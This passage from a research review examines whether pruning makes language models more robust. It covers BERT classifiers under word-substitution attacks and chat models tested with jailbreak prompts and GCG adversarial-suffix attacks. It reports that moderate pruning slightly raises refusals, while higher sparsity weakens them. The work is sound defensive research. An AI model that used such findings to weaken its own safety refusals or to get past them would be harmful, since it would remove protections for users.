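Fu and colleagues also propose using one random network for several datasets, with a different mask for each. They note that an adversarially trained network does worse when several datasets share it. Sharing a random network could save a lot of storage on a device that has to switch between tasks, though the device must still recreate the weights in working memory before running the network. Each new dataset also needs its own mask search, which takes the full amount of computation, 800 in the example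 above.

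## Does pruning protect language models?

Language models process words instead of pixel values, so an attacker can't make the invisible changes that fool image classifiers. Robustness means giving the right label after the text is reworded for a text classifier, and refusing harmful requests even when they come in a hostile prompt, known as a jailbreak, for a chat model. Pruned models have scored better on both tests, but the largest gains for classifiers needed adversarial examples to choose which weights to remove. For chat models, the gains from ordinary pruning are small and can turn into losses at higher sparsity.

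### Text has no small ball of permitted changes

An attack can shift a pixel value slightly, for example by 8/255, but it can only replace a word with another word. The number of replaced words is a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Replacing "good" with either "great" or "bad" in a film review changes one word, but only "bad" should change the label. Researchers therefore rely on rules of thumb, such as allowing only synonyms. According to *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), these rules only roughly approximate how people process language, and many of the resulting attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

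Training can't cover all the permitted rewordings either. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) notes that this number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Adversarial training for text usually perturbs word embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers a model converts words into. PGD can search a norm ball around an embedding, but the perturbed embedding it finds usually matches no real word. The robustness then has to transfer to a different kind of perturbation, real rewordings.

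A successful attack on a chat model is hard to define because someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for large language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than earlier ones.

### Robust tickets in BERT

Zheng and colleagues looked for robust sub-networks in BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Their method has four steps:

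1. Fine-tune BERT on ordinary texts for the task, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones.
2. Freeze the weights and learn a mask for 20 epochs. The loss comes from adversarially perturbed embeddings, with a penalty on the number of weights kept.
3. Delete the weights that the learned mask is least likely to keep.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tune them on ordinary texts.

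Adversarial examples affect only the mask, so this is meaning (b). The weights are then trained in the ordinary way. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under the TextFooler attack, both in per cent. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and AG News contains news articles. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that perturbs embeddings.

| BERT classifier | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
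| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.1 / 12.2 | 94.7 / 14.9 | 92.0 / 5.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.8 / 27.2 | 95.2 / 24.3 | 91.6 / 14.4 |
| Robust ticket | 93.8 / 55.6 | 94.9 / 28.5 | 90.9 / 26.7 |
| Ticket from a search without adversarial examples | 93.4 / 5.4 | 94.5 / 8.8 | 91.2 / 3.5 |
| Robust ticket with new random weights, then fine-tuned | 87.9 / 0.2 | 92.4 / 0.4 | 83.1 / 2.1 |

On IMDB, the ticket scored between 55% and 58% under each of the three attacks that Zheng and colleagues tried, while ordinary BERT scored between 8% and 26%. They tested sparsities from 10% to 90% and reported the most robust ticket for each dataset, which somewhat favours their method. The reported tickets had sparsities of only 20% to 40%.

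The fourth row reports a control that HYDRA's experiment on hidden sub-networks lacked. In BERT, a search without adversarial examples produced tickets that were less robust than the unpruned network on all three datasets, so sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain. The pattern of connections alone doesn't explain it either, because the tickets lost their robustness when the surviving weights started from new random values (last row).

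The robustness survives the fourth step, which is surprising because ordinary fine-tuning removed nearly all the robustness of the adversarially trained image classifiers described earlier. Zheng and colleagues suggest that some pre-trained weights contribute nothing to accuracy but make BERT vulnerable. If so, deleting them would stop fine-tuning from using them. The text attacks may also be weaker tests than AutoAttack.

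### Finding the mask in a fraction of an epoch

The search by Zheng and colleagues takes more computation than the adversarial training it is meant to replace. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (Xi, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured the search, including the final fine-tuning, at 0.4 times the speed of PGD training. It also found that a mask over larger structures settles much sooner, typically within 0.15 to 0.3 epochs.

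The method prunes attention heads, which combine information from different words, and the neurons in the layers between them. Each head and neuron gets an importance coefficient that multiplies its output. The search adjusts the weights and coefficients together on adversarial examples, with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. Twenty times per epoch, it compares the current pruning mask with the previous one, and it stops once the difference has stayed below 0.1 for five comparisons in a row. The method then deletes a sixth of the heads and 20% to 40% of the neurons, resets the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tunes them for ten epochs on ordinary texts.

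This is again meaning (b), because the reset discards everything the weights learned from adversarial examples. RobustBird, the early-ticket method for image classifiers, instead uses adversarial examples only to train the weights. The next table gives percentage accuracy under TextFooler, with training speed relative to PGD in brackets.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.8 (9.4×) | 17.9 (10.1×) | 28.6 (6.8×) |
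| PGD training | 30.2 (1.0×) | 18.1 (1.0×) | 36.8 (1.0×) |
| FreeLB | 35.0 (1.2×) | 29.4 (1.4×) | 34.8 (1.3×) |
| Tickets of Zheng and colleagues | 58.6 (0.4×) | 28.6 (0.4×) | 35.2 (0.4×) |
| Early robust tickets | 63.8 (12.6×) | 28.8 (13.7×) | 41.0 (7.0×) |

The claimed speed-up of 7 to 13 times comes mostly from fine-tuning on ordinary texts, which is already 7 to 10 times faster than PGD training. Pruning the network increases the speed by up to about a third. Because the pruning is structured, the finished classifier should run faster too.

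On IMDB, the early tickets were more than twice as robust as PGD training under TextFooler, and they scored 63.0% under BERT-Attack, against 21.8% for PGD training. The results on the other datasets are less clear. FreeLB was slightly better than the early tickets on SST-2 under all three attacks, and PGD training was better on AG News under TextBugger, by 56.4% to 50.0%. The early tickets led by 4.2 points on AG News under TextFooler, but this was measured on 500 texts, too few to rule out chance.

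Robustness also depends heavily on how pruning is divided among layers. On IMDB, deleting the same share of heads and neurons from every layer reduced accuracy under TextFooler from 63.8% to 1.2%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. The best image-pruning methods also let layers keep different shares, but the effect there was never this large.

The two studies' results for ordinary BERT differ enough to raise a doubt about the attacks. It scored 14.9% on AG News and 5.0% on SST-2 in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but 28.6% and 17.9% in those by Xi and colleagues. On AG News, Xi and colleagues' ordinary network scored as high as Zheng and colleagues' robust ticket. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs, while Zheng and colleagues used BERT's default settings, apparently three epochs. Longer training often makes a classifier more confident, which can hamper an attack without making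 the classifier more robust, as Croce and Hein found with images. Neither study checked whether higher confidence explains part of the tickets' scores. Researchers could test this by rescaling the output scores of the tickets and the ordinary networks to the same average confidence before attacking them.

### More refusals after moderate pruning

Chat models are usually trained to refuse harmful requests. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, tested whether pruning alone makes these refusals harder to get around. They pruned three 7-billion-parameter models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2) and did not fine-tune them afterwards.

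Their pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size and by the strength of the input it multiplies:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

Here X_j is the list of values that input j takes across a sample of text. A weight of 0.5 on an input of strength 1 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.2 on an input of strength 4 scores 0.8. Wanda would delete the first weight, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the second. Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers because this improved safety more than pruning other layers or the whole network.

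They wrote 225 harmful requests and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,250 tests. Only refusals counted as safe. Even an inadequate or incorrect attempt to comply counted as a successful jailbreak, so a model couldn't improve its score just by becoming less capable.

LLaMA-2 refused most often before pruning, and its refusal rate also rose the most, by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm at 20% sparsity. At 30% sparsity, it became less safe than the original model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly changed.

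Two further tests on LLaMA-2 add little evidence that pruning protects the model. With harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, the unpruned model failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts. The number fell to 14 at 20% sparsity and rose to 25 at 30%. The other test used an automated attack called GCG on only ten requests. The attack succeeded on four against the unpruned model, none at 30% sparsity, and four at 40%. Hasan and colleagues call the result at 30% statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but a two-sided exact test gives about 0.09, and 30% was the best of four sparsities.

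They attribute the gain to regularisation, and found that pruning shifts the models' attention from the surrounding text to the harmful request. This shift also peaked at 20% sparsity. The pruning uses no adversarial examples, which fits meaning (a). However, the refusals came from earlier safety training, and the model with the most safety training gained the most, so the result is closer to the inherited robustness of meaning (c).

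### Later safety tests of compressed models

Later studies mostly find that pruning weakens protection at higher sparsity. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models to 50% sparsity and tested them on 100 harmful requests. When they pruned with Wanda and used ordinary instructions to score the weights, the success rate of an adversarial-suffix attack rose from 9% to 24% on Llama-2 and from 1% to 13% on Llama-3. When they used harmful requests and refusals instead, the rates rose only to 13% and 4%. The choice of scoring text can therefore greatly affect how well a pruned model resists attack, even though no weights are trained.

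This doesn't contradict Hasan and colleagues, whose gains had already reversed at 30% sparsity. But *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a steady loss starting at much lower sparsities in a model that processes both images and text. The table shows the model's replies to harmful requests after Wanda pruning, as percentages.

| Sparsity | Coherent refusal | Incoherent reply | Harmful reply |
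|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |

Between 30% and 50% sparsity, harmful replies became less common, but the model also refused less often and produced far more nonsense. A test that counted only harmful replies would show an improvement.

This problem affects how to read the results of *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (Li, Wang and Duan, 2026), which counted every reply that a safety classifier labelled safe. The paper tested models that process images and text, and gave them a safety prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests. Ordinary Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity lowered the average share of safe replies from 78.0% to 70.4% in one model and raised it from 86.6% to 94.4% in another.

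Their own method keeps the weights that respond to the safety prompt. It replaces the input strength in Wanda's score with the increase that the prompt causes:

$$\text{Score}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\sqrt{\max(S_j,0)},\qquad S_j=\|A_j^{S}\|_2^2-\|A_j^{NS}\|_2^2$$

A_j^S and A_j^NS are the values of input j with and without the prompt. If the squared strength rises from 9 to 13, S is 4 and a weight of 0.3 scores 0.6. If the squared strength falls, every weight on that input scores zero and is among the first pruned. At 50% sparsity, this method reached 83.5% and 96.5% on the same two models. It chooses the mask using harmful images but no jailbreaks, so it fits meaning (a) in the same limited way as Hasan and colleagues' method.

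*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports from earlier research that safety behaviour can depend on a small share of a model's weights, so pruning can also weaken that behaviour. But the evidence is mixed. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, the refusal rate at 50% sparsity was 32.5% after removing 30 components thought to be critical to safety, and 32.6% after removing random components.

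Pruning can also be designed to protect refusals. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) uses harmful and harmless prompts to identify structures to keep. With 30% pruning, three models refused up to 50% more often than with the same kind of pruning without this protection. Harmful prompts help choose the mask, as in meaning (b), but the method preserves earlier safety training, as in (c). *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reduced unsafe replies from 24.2% to 4.33% in Mistral-Nemo and from 15.8% to 3.83% in Mistral-Small by pruning in several rounds. Pruning a uniform 3% in a single pass brought only modest safety gains and made the model less useful.

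### A pruned copy for generating attacks

Pruning can also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training instead of replacing it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin et al., 2026) uses a pruned copy of a language model to generate adversarial examples, then trains the full model on them. The method builds on latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's internal representations instead of its input text. Eight steps of PGD take up about two thirds of the computation in LAT, so running them on a smaller copy can save a substantial part of it.

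The copy omits the lowest-scoring 25% of the neurons in the layers between the attention layers. A neuron's score is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, summed over a small sample of clean texts. An activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, while an activation of 0.5 with a gradient of 1 adds 0.5. Training leaves the full model's original weights frozen and adjusts only an added module with at most 0.0203% as many parameters.

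The table shows the percentage of GCG attacks that succeeded against the resulting classifiers, so lower is better. R2D2 is a form of adversarial training on attacked texts. EnronSpam is a spam-detection dataset, and PasswordMatch is a synthetic task with very short inputs.

| Data and model | No defence | R2D2 | LAT | Pruned copy and small module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 58 | 2 | 15 |
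| IMDB, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99 | 35 | 10 | 26 |
| IMDB, Pythia-1.4B | 97 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| EnronSpam, Pythia-1.4B | 96 | 11 | 29 | 8 |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | 92 | 4 | 88 | 52 |

On IMDB, the method needed 29.6% less computation per training step than LAT on average, but it was less robust than LAT with all three models. On EnronSpam, attacks succeeded least often against the method, though the difference from R2D2 was only about three texts out of 100. On PasswordMatch, attacks succeeded 52% of the time against the method, compared with 4% against R2D2. He et al. suggest that training on internal perturbations transfers poorly when the attack text is about as long as the input, which would also explain why attacks succeeded 88% of the time against LAT.

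This result belongs under meaning (d) because the method adversarially fine-tunes a normally trained classifier and saves computation on each step. It uses the pruned copy only during training, and the finished classifier is the full model with its added module. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so it is not yet clear whether the method would help a chat model resist jailbreaks.

The copy also has to stay similar enough to the full model. With Pythia on IMDB, GCG attacks succeeded 26% of the time after training with an unpruned copy, 33% with 25% of the neurons removed, and 89% with 50% removed. Removing a random 25% raised the rate to 95%. Adversarial examples made on a poor copy don't exploit the full model's weaknesses, so training on them does little to correct those weaknesses.
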